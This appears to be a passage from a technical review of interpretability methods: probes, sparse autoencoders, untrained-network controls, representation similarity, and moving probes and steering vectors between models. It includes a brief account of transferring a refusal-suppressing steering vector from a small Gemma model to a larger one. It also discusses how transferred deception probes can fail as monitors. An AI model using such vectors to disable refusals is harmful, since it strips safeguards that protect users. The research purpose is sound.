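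## What a successful probe or autoencoder does and does not show

That experiment would also need untrained networks as a control, because a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose the inputs a and b are each 1 or −1 and the concept is whether they are equal. No weighted sum of a and b separates the equal cases from the unequal ones. But if a layer has the units ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b), their sum is 2 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The layer doesn't have to be trained for this to work, because a probe can almost always find a weighted sum of hundreds of ReLU units with random weights that also separates the two cases.

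A probe can therefore appear to work on a new architecture when its accuracy comes from the network's width and the probe's own training.

### Comparison with untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photos of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. For a probe, the test works as follows:

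1. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Give the network new random weights B times, and train a new probe each time.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to BERT, an older transformer. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The sentiment result is not very surprising, because the probes used an average over all tokens, which depends on the words in a review even when the weights are random. As in the LSTM experiments, word choice alone predicts sentiment fairly well.

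A probe can succeed on a layer because the concept was already easy to read from the model's input. An input-only control checks for this by training the same probe on the token embeddings, pixels or game board. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in BERT's token embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer. Similarly, a probe that finds Breakout's paddle in a world model shows little about what the model computed, because the same probe does almost as well on the raw pixels. A layer where the probe does no better than the control may still contain the concept.

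### Decodable but a small part of the activation

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ask how much of an activation a set of variables accounts for. They call a network a linear world model of the variables z if its activation is

f(x) = Wz + μ + ε

Here z is rescaled so that its entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, W and μ are constant, and ε is the remainder. The remainder must be uncorrelated with z, and its variance must be at most σ² times that of Wz. If σ² is small, nearly all the variation in the activation is a linear function of the variables.

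An ordinary probe predicts the variables z from the activation f. Their main test does the reverse, predicting f from z with a linear regression. The reverse R² is the share of the variance in f that z explains.

For example, let z and an unrelated variable n each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be (z, 7n). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads z perfectly, but the two entries have variances of 1 and 49, so the reverse R² is only 1/50, or 0.02. Suppose that in a new setting, a fifth of the second entry leaks into the first. The probe then returns z + 1.4n, which always has the same sign as n, so it is right only half the time. If the activation were (7z, n), the probe's output would still always have the same sign as z after the same leak.

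Kutluozen and colleagues use two further tests. Spectral concentration measures whether the directions with the most variance are linear functions of z, and a transfer test checks whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another.

The first experiments applied these tests to small simulated networks with two known variables. In networks with about 100 units or more, ordinary probes read both variables almost perfectly even when the weights were random, but the reverse R² was only about 0.2. Training a network with 1,024 units to report the variables raised the reverse R² to 0.78, and adding a penalty on large weights raised it to 0.99.

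They then tested DINOv3, a vision transformer, on cartoon scenes with 12 known positions of people and animals:

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Probe correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Pretraining clearly adds structure, although the first row overstates the difference. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the probe's regularisation, the untrained network reached 0.66. An untrained control is fair only if the researcher tunes its probe as carefully as the trained network's. The reverse R² of a ResNet-50 was also 0.105 higher than that of its untrained version, so the result is not limited to transformers.

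The linear world model is too strict a requirement for transfer. If 100 independent concepts contribute equally to an activation, each accounts for only 1% of its variance. Probes decoded positions better from larger versions of DINOv3, but those versions had a lower reverse R², and Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose networks to meet their definition. They also acknowledge that variance-based tests underrate concepts in superposition. A low reverse R² is a good reason to test a probe under new conditions, but it doesn't prove that the probe is wrong.

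### From reading a quantity to controlling it

In Sokoban, a probe's accuracy did not predict how well it could steer the agent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper contrast between probe accuracy and steering in OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its main network is a transformer, so the experiment does not test steering without a residual stream. It does test steering through a nonlinear readout, which AlphaZero and Dreamer also have, because a small nonlinear network called the action head converts the last layer's activations into the next eight actions.

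In a simulated task, the robot had to put two mugs on plates. Jeong and colleagues trained static probes to read quantities such as a mug's current height. They also trained action-conditioned probes, which predict how a given sequence of actions will change the quantity. Let z be the activation, u(z) the actions that the head computes from it, and S(u) a list of numbers that summarises those actions. The predicted change is c·S(u), where c depends on the current situation. The steering direction follows from the chain rule:

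1. Add αd to z, where d is the direction to be found.
2. The summary of the actions then changes at the rate Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of S(u(z)) with respect to z.
3. The predicted quantity changes at the rate c·(Jd), which equals (Jᵀc)·d.
4. Among directions of equal length, this rate is highest when d points along Jᵀc.

The vector c describes which actions help, and multiplying it by Jᵀ gives a change in the activation that makes the head output them. We hold c fixed in this calculation because steering changes the robot's actions but not the mug's position.

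Suppose that the first entry of z is the mug's current height, the head computes a single action u = ReLU(2z₂ − z₁), and each unit of action raises the mug by 0.5. At z = (1, 2), the action is 3 and the mug rises by 1.5. Adding the static probe's direction, (1, 0), changes z to (2, 2), which encodes a higher mug, but the action falls to 2 and the mug rises by only 1.

The derivatives of the action are J = (−1, 2), and c = 0.5, so Jᵀc = (−0.5, 1). Adding this vector to z gives (0.5, 3), which produces an action of 5.5 and raises the mug by 2.75. The direction depends on the state. At z = (5, 2), the ReLU's output and derivatives are both zero, so the calculation gives no direction.

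Jeong and colleagues tested seven quantities in 20 held-out states each. They moved the activation by up to 4% of its length in both directions, and counted a response as monotone if the quantity rose almost steadily with α (a rank correlation of at least 0.8). These are the totals over all 140 states:

| Direction | Monotone response | Larger effect than all three random directions | Median effect, by quantity |
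|---|---|---|---|
| Best direction according to the simulator | 100% | 99% | 9.0 to 12.9 mm |
| Action-conditioned probe, carried through the head | 99% | 99% | 8.9 to 12.9 mm |
| Action-conditioned probe, used directly | 82% | 55% | 0.4 to 9.2 mm |
| Static probe | 34% | 14% | −11.3 to 3.5 mm |
| Random | About 45% | Not applicable | −1.8 to 0.6 mm |

Random directions do so well in the first column because a network's response to a small edit is nearly a straight line, and almost half of such lines slope upwards, so the 82% is less impressive than it looks. The static probes predicted the heights of the two mugs with an R² of about 0.96, but steering along their directions did not produce a monotone rise in any of the 40 states tested.

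To train the action-conditioned probes, the method that succeeded, Jeong and colleagues ran 32 action sequences from each of 404 simulated states, which would be slow on a real robot. They tested only one task and chose states in which the actions made a large difference. After 2.4 seconds of repeated steering towards the yellow-and-white mug, the robot's hand was about 3 cm closer to that mug than without steering, but it was still heading for the white one.

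### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

SAEs can also give plausible results on untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used autointerpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts its activity. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

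Defenders of SAEs blame the scoring method. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter points out that features active on a single token are the easiest to describe, and random networks have plenty of them. The commenter quotes a 2023 Anthropic paper that used random weights as a control. The researchers found many single-token features but could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues' measurements support the commenter's point. Features from random networks were concentrated on fewer different tokens and, unlike features from trained networks, did not become more varied in deeper layers. Because random networks also produce single-token features, HyenaDNA's features for single DNA letters are weak evidence of transfer.

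Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what activates each feature. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

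| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The soft-frozen SAE also came close on automated descriptions, scoring 0.88 against 0.90.

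Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. If r is the random starting direction and f is a real feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls. They did clearly worse at editing in this layer, but came within about 0.04 of the trained SAEs in a later layer and in Llama 3 8B. Across all models and baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

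Their synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. They generated activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

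### Unreliable benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs, and found that two failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only the probe for that class loses accuracy. Spurious correlation removal deletes features to reduce a probe's bias. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs received more training. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

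The other tests were better but often too noisy to separate similar SAEs. Chanin compared four variants of one design, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that reconstruction can be good even when an SAE misses most features.

Probing with a few SAE features was the most reliable measure. On synthetic data, SAEs whose feature directions were closer to the true ones generally scored higher. On a real language model, a version with 113 data sets gave almost the same result each time. The default version has only five data sets, and Chanin estimates that a single run of it with one feature cannot reliably detect differences below 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues also used five data sets, so their gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is weak evidence of whether training helps.

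SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods. Chanin cites studies in which ordinary probes outperformed SAE-based ones and difference-in-means vectors steered better than SAE features. The steering result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply paper whose title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

### The minimum evidence for transfer

A claim that a tool works on a new architecture needs at least four checks. Researchers have already run each of them on networks other than transformers:

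| Check | Mistake it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool on an untrained copy | Width or random mixing explains the result | Probes for hidden states worked on trained LSTMs and GRUs but not on untrained ones |
| Same tool on the input alone | The network added nothing | McGrath and colleagues also probed AlphaZero's board input |
| Causal intervention, compared with random directions of equal length | The network does not use the direction, or any large edit has the same effect | Bush and colleagues compared their edits to Sokoban plans with random vectors |
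| Test outside the training distribution | The tool relies on a correlation that holds only in familiar cases | Probes trained on Mamba's correct answers to easy questions also worked when it answered hard ones falsely |

For an SAE, the first check should include both an untrained network and versions of the SAE with frozen parts. The scores should cover features that respond to more than a single token or pixel pattern. For steering, the size of the effect matters as well as its sign, because almost half of random directions push a quantity the intended way.

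How much each check matters depends on the use. A monitor that only has to detect misuse can work even if the network never uses the probe's direction, but it must keep working on unfamiliar inputs. Steering depends on the intervention's effect, so a direction can steer well even if its probe is inaccurate. A claim about what the network has learned needs the untrained and input-only controls most, because they help rule out the data or the tool as the source of the concept.

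## Similarity between architectures, and moving tools between models

Repeating these checks for every new model takes time and concept labels. If different networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, a researcher might be able to translate a probe or steering vector from one network to another instead of starting again. The matched SAE features in Mamba and Pythia are some evidence of this similarity.

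### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photo and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, so a network that models photos well and one that models captions well must capture some of the same facts.

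Huh and colleagues expect similarity to grow with scale for three reasons. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and larger networks are more biased towards simple solutions. They also acknowledge that networks with different kinds of input may never converge completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

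Activations from two networks can have different lengths and coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compare relations between inputs instead. They run both networks on the same n inputs, find each input's k nearest neighbours in each network, and measure how many of these neighbours the networks share:

overlap = mean over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of input i's k neighbours in network A. With n inputs, the expected fraction of neighbours that two unrelated networks share is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs. In comparisons between a vision model and a language model, the vision model receives the images and the language model receives their captions.

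"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets by measuring how many nearest neighbours two models shared for the same images. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another, while weak models varied more. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models. This overlap with language models was highest for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and fell after CLIP was trained further on image labels alone.

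### Shared neighbours, different distances

Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart the neighbours are. Suppose that two networks represent each of five pictures by a single number:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 21 |

With k = 1, the overlap is perfect. For example, the cat's nearest neighbour is the wolf in both networks. But the cat and the wolf are 2 apart in A and 9 apart in B, where the cat is almost as close to the car. A probe that separates animals from vehicles with a threshold at 8 works in A but classifies the cat in B as a vehicle. Refitting the threshold to 15 corrects the error.

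Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does depend on distances. It subtracts each network's average activation from its activations, computes the dot product for every pair of inputs, and takes the cosine similarity between the two networks' sets of dot products. Each activation in the table is a single number, so CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, or 0.91.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can look more similar by chance. For unrelated networks, CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of entries in an activation and n is the number of inputs, so wider networks get higher scores. Deeper networks can also get higher scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks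 have 2,304, and the highest random score tends to rise with the number of pairs.

Their correction shuffles which inputs belong together and repeats the whole search for the best match many times. If s is the real score and c a high percentile of the shuffled ones, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

After this correction, CKA and other global measures no longer grew much with scale. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models still grew, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are close to which.

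Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself can remove a global trend. For example, if the best CKA is 0.40 for a small model and 0.45 for a large one, with chance thresholds of 0.20 and 0.35, the calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the increase becomes a decrease. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

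*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a global structure, the minimum spanning tree, does converge after calibration. This tree connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the example, both networks have the same tree, dog–wolf–cat–car–truck. Agreement on these trees generally grew with model capacity, but the trend flattened when the comparison required connection lengths to match more closely.

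The result for trees adds less than it appears to, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the connection from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, these make up three of the four connections. Shi and colleagues found that they make up about 88% of the connections that vision and language models share. The evidence is therefore much stronger for shared neighbours than for shared distances.

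### Similarity without training

Similarity scores, like probes, need an untrained control. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models but 0.864 for copies with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 compared with 0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less similar.

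*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found the same reversal for CKA but not for neighbour overlap. Between Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5, CKA in the middle layers was about 0.01 in the trained models and 0.81 in untrained ones. Neighbour overlap was 0.18 to 0.30 in the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 in the untrained ones. A few very large activations in the trained models may dominate CKA, whereas neighbour overlap is less sensitive to them. This comparison covers only one pair of models and a small set of words, so it does not settle why the two studies disagree about neighbour overlap. Both studies show that a high CKA alone is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

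### Universality in recurrent networks

Researchers can also compare recurrent networks by how their states change over time. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks included LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler designs, and varied in size and activation function. One task was to remember three bits, as Sussillo and Barak's network did.

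They first compared the geometry of the activations with SVCCA, a similarity score based on highly correlated directions in two networks. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In some cases, a trained network was more similar to an untrained network of the same type than to a trained network of another type.

They then located each network's fixed points, started the network close to each point 100 times and recorded where it went. This gave a graph of which fixed points lead to which others. For the memory task, the graphs were very similar across architectures. A typical network had stable points separated by saddle points, like Sussillo and Barak's.

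The task itself explains part of this agreement, since any network that solves it has to distinguish the eight combinations of three bits. Still, the agreement suggests which knowledge about a tool might carry over between architectures. If a push has to cross a saddle point to change a memory in a GRU, a push in an LSTM on the same task will probably have to pass a threshold too, but the researcher has to find its direction and strength again.

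### Carrying a tool through a linear map

Suppose that a researcher wants to move a tool from model A to model B. They can run both models on the same texts, without concept labels, and fit one linear map in each direction:

- h_B ≈ M h_A + b
- h_A ≈ N h_B + c

A steering vector v describes a change in A's activation h_A. Adding v to h_A changes M h_A + b by Mv, since the constant b cancels, so the steering vector for B is Mv.

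A probe with weights w computes a score from A's activation. To use it on B, the researcher translates B's activation back into A's space:

w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The weights for B are therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map.

The two rules can give different results even if v and w are the same. Let M double the first number and leave the second unchanged, so that N halves the first number. If v and w are both (1, 1), the steering vector for B is (2, 1) but the probe for B is (0.5, 1). The activation (3, 1) has a score of 4 in A. Its counterpart in B is (6, 1), and the probe for B gives it the same score, 0.5·6 + 1 = 4. Using the steering vector as the probe would give 2·6 + 1 = 13. The first number is twice as large in B, so a steering vector has to change it by twice as much and a probe has to give it half the weight.

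If M is a rotation, the rules for probes and steering vectors agree, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse. For example, a quarter turn that changes (x, y) to (−y, x) changes (1, 1) to (−1, 1) whether it is a probe or a steering vector. In general, an SAE needs both rules, because its encoder reads activations as a probe does and its decoder writes directions as steering does.

Shared neighbours do not guarantee a good linear map. In the five-picture example, a map that keeps the dog at 0 and the wolf at 1 must also leave the cat at 3, but B places it at 10.

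### Models that differ in size

The easiest case is a pair of models from the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Averaged over eight data sets, probes transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 160-million-parameter version did about as well as probes trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors for the output language transferred between the Gemma models well for some languages and poorly for others.

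Transferred SAEs were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that an SAE from a model whose activation vectors have fewer dimensions can read and write only part of the larger model's activation space. However, in the Pythia pair, starting training from a transferred SAE reduced the computation needed for a good reconstruction by 30 to 50%.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) took a vector that stops the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from refusing harmful requests and applied it to the 9-billion-parameter version. The transferred vector reduced refusals about as well as the larger model's own vector, though they tested only 15 responses at each steering strength. This matters for security because an attacker could prepare such a vector on a small model and use it on a larger one.

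### Models from different families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved tools for truthfulness and sentiment between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B. LLaMA and Gemma are transformers, while most of Qwen3.5's layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, so some of these pairs differ in architecture as well as in size and training. However, all the tools operated on residual streams, not on Qwen's recurrent state.

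Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the transferred one would have 0.88 to 0.93, and would misrank 7 to 12% of pairs of positive and negative examples instead of 3%. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 combinations of models and concepts. Different architectures evidently did not prevent transfer. For sentiment, both tools kept at least 80% when moved from LLaMA or Gemma to Qwen.

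Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which Sadeghi and Becker fitted to neutral text. The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

The results are weaker for more demanding tests. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly. On models other than the one it was trained on, a probe averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions these probes relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers, so the models hardly seem to use them.

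Cárdenas Piepereit tried to transfer whole activations between models with a small nonlinear network. Between three decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right, a translated activation matched the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50% of cases. For FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions, the figure was 5%, the same as chance. Inserting translated activations during text generation had a significant effect in only one of three pairs of models. In that pair, the output matched the source question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from the wrong question. In the other two pairs, the output never matched, even though the translated activations had been about as accurate.

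### From language to vision

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, November 2026) used rotations to move steering vectors from language models to vision models. The steering vectors come from the Jacobian lens. For each word, this method finds the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. Image classifiers have a corresponding direction for each class.

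The transfer works as follows:

1. Compute these directions in both models.
2. Fit one rotation that aligns the directions for a set of matching words or classes.
3. Apply the rotation to a word that was not in this set.
4. Add the result to the receiving model's activations and measure the effect.

To make a model see an elephant instead of a dog, Murphy and Brostow rotated the difference between the two words' directions and added it to the activations for a photo's patches. These are the average effects, compared with those of the receiving model's own vectors:

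| Receiving model | Measure | Rotated vector | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, answers questions about images | Names the new object | 87% | 99% |
| SDXL, generates images | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
| Image classifiers trained without text | Rise in the class's relative score | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| Language models, with vectors from the classifiers | Rise in the word's relative score | 3.1 | 15.7 |

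Qwen3-VL and SDXL were trained on images paired with text, which could explain their alignment with language models. The classifiers were trained only on images and numbered classes, so they provide better evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. In the classifiers, transferred vectors had only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors, and about two-thirds of the rise also appeared in related classes. A vector for one breed of dog, for instance, might mostly promote dogs in general.

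This shows transfer between kinds of data, but it isn't a hard test of transfer between architectures, because the classifiers and Qwen3-VL are transformers. In SDXL, the researchers edited the output of the text encoders, which are transformers too. The method also failed for DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision transformers trained without class labels. Their activations resembled those of language models, but the directions that controlled their outputs did not, so similar activations are not enough to predict that a steering vector will transfer.

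### Refitting and checking a safety probe

Similarity between two models is a reason to expect that a concept readable in one will be readable in the other, and that a refitted tool will work. It does not guarantee this for any particular concept, because similarity scores average over everything the models represent. Suppose model A's activation has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 99 and 1, and the second entry marks deception. If model B has only the first entry, the CKA between the models is still above 0.9999, but no probe can find deception in B.

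This problem especially affects safety probes, because the behaviour they should detect is rare in the ordinary text that researchers use to fit maps. A map can therefore be accurate on average but wrong for the inputs that matter. A transferred probe can still save work, for example by selecting which of the new model's outputs people should label first. Before relying on it as a monitor, developers need labelled examples from the new model, including harmful ones, to refit the probe, reset its threshold and measure how many cases it misses.

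## Finding concept labels for agents without language

For a language model, researchers can write the examples that a probe or steering vector needs, such as the same question with an honest and a dishonest answer. An agent that sees pixels and outputs moves can't read these examples, so its labels have to come from its environment or behaviour.

Some safety concepts also have no agreed definition in such an agent's world. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack reliable examples of it even for language models, because the label depends on what a system believes and wants. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want to mislead its owner, or may only have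 learned that whining opens the door. To find out, one has to change the situation, for example by having the owner look sceptical, and see whether the dog gives up.

An agent alone in a maze has nobody to deceive. In a game with several players, a researcher could define deception as making a misleading move only when an opponent can see it, but that definition would apply only to that game.

### Sources of labels

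| Source | Cost | Main bias | Concepts it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator variables | Very low | Covers only what the program stores | Objects, positions, contacts |
| Expert programs, such as a chess engine's evaluation | Low once written | The program's own judgements | Concepts that experts can define exactly |
| The agent's later behaviour | Very low | Records what happened, not what the agent intended | Plans that the agent carries out |
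| Matched environments that differ in one object | Two runs per pair | The vector may represent the object at one place only | Objects that someone can add or remove |
| Success or failure of an episode | One run and a check of the result | Time and task difficulty also predict failure | Whatever goes with failure, without a name |
| Reward | Several runs and a scoring rule | Favours anything that raises the score | Behaviours that someone can score |
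| Vision-language model | Under a dollar per thousand labels | Systematic mistakes | Things that are visible and easy to describe |
| Unsupervised features named afterwards | Training an SAE, then naming its features | Names that sound right but don't hold | Concepts that people recognise in examples |

Simulator variables are the best source of concept labels where they exist. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) took exact labels from the source code of DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent needs a key to open a door. They trained agents that predict concepts and then choose actions from those predictions. To reduce the number of labels needed, they chose to label states that were spread out in time and on which several concept predictors disagreed. In DoorKey, 300 labels were enough, compared with 4 million for a method that labels every state the agent visits. Someone labeling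 states by hand for a probe could choose them the same way.

An experimenter can also use a variable that is missing from the training data as the label. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on records of agents pursuing subgoals. The records did not include the subgoals, but linear probes on the residual stream deep in the network could decode them.

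### A rule for "the agent intends to take the key"

Suppose that we have recorded episodes from a world like DoorKey, without hidden labels for the agent's goals. A rule based on later behaviour could be:

1. Leave out every step at which the agent already has the key.
2. Label a step "yes" if the agent picks up the key within the next 10 steps.
3. Label it "no" if the recording covers the next 10 steps and the agent does not pick up the key in them.
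4. Leave out the remaining steps, because the recording ends too soon to tell.

If the agent picks up the key at step 14, steps 4 to 13 count as "yes" and steps 1 to 3 as "no". If an episode ends at step 20 and the agent never takes the key, steps 1 to 10 count as "no" and steps 11 to 20 are excluded.

The rule itself creates a misleading correlation, because the "yes" steps in an episode are usually the ones closest to the key. Suppose that 100 labelled steps divide as follows:

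| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Near the key | 45 | 5 |
| Far from the key | 5 | 45 |

A probe that detects only whether the agent is near the key is right 90% of the time. If we test it on five steps from each of the four groups, it is right in 10 of 20 cases, no better than guessing.

Balancing the test in this way works only for variables that someone has thought of. If the agent takes the key only when the door is locked, a probe for "the door is locked" could still pass. Adding a second key that fits the same lock would separate the door being locked from the agent taking the first key, since the door would be locked in every episode but the agent would take that key only in some. Adding the probe's direction to the activations when the door is already open would test for a causal effect. If the agent then fetches the key more often than with random vectors of the same length, the direction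 influences its choice.

Later behaviour can also differ from what the agent intended at the time. The Sokoban player sometimes replaced a plan within a few ticks, and this rule would label the abandoned plan "no". Judging intention from the path so far is even harder. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a model meant to approximate the best possible observer identified an agent's goal in 34.8% of cases after half the path and 67.7% after 90%.

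### Predicting failure from outcomes

Much of the recent work on outcome labels concerns vision-language-action models, which are robot-control models like the one Jeong and colleagues steered. These models read text, but rewording an instruction doesn't produce labelled examples of a bad grasp.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, 500 times on ten simulated tasks and labelled each run by its outcome. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on residual-stream activations, then used logistic regression to predict failure from the features' average activity over 40 steps. The AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations.

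Such scores are hard to interpret because successful runs end early, so nearly all runs still going at a late step are failures. A warning may also come too late to be useful. Rogers and colleagues therefore restored saved simulator states, let the robot continue from each several times, and located the point after which it had at most a 10% chance of success. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for raw activations, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. At one alarm threshold, the predictor caught 88% of failures in time but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful runs. At a stricter threshold, it caught 33% of failures in time and raised an alarm in 14% of successful runs.

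Task difficulty is another possible confounder. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs on one task and 12% on another, so a predictor that only recognised the task would do better than chance. Comparing runs of the same task would remove this advantage.

### Steering from successes and failures

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, used outcome labels to improve robot policies. They needed only 15 runs per task, as long as these included both successes and failures. Instead of adding a vector, COAST rescales directions in activation space according to how much the activations vary along them:

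1. For the successful runs, give each direction a factor s = λ/(λ + 1/a²), where λ is the variance along it and a is a setting.
2. Compute a factor f for the failed runs in the same way.
3. Combine them into c = 1/(1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1), which is large only if s is large and f is small.
4. During a new run, multiply the activation along that direction by 1 − β + βc, where β sets the strength.

This version assumes that successes and failures vary along the same set of directions; the full method uses matrices. With a = 1, two directions might have these values:

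| | Variance, successes | Variance, failures | s | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Direction 2 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

With β = 0.5, the first direction keeps 55% of its activation and the second keeps 87%. The method mainly suppresses directions that vary as much in failures as in successes.

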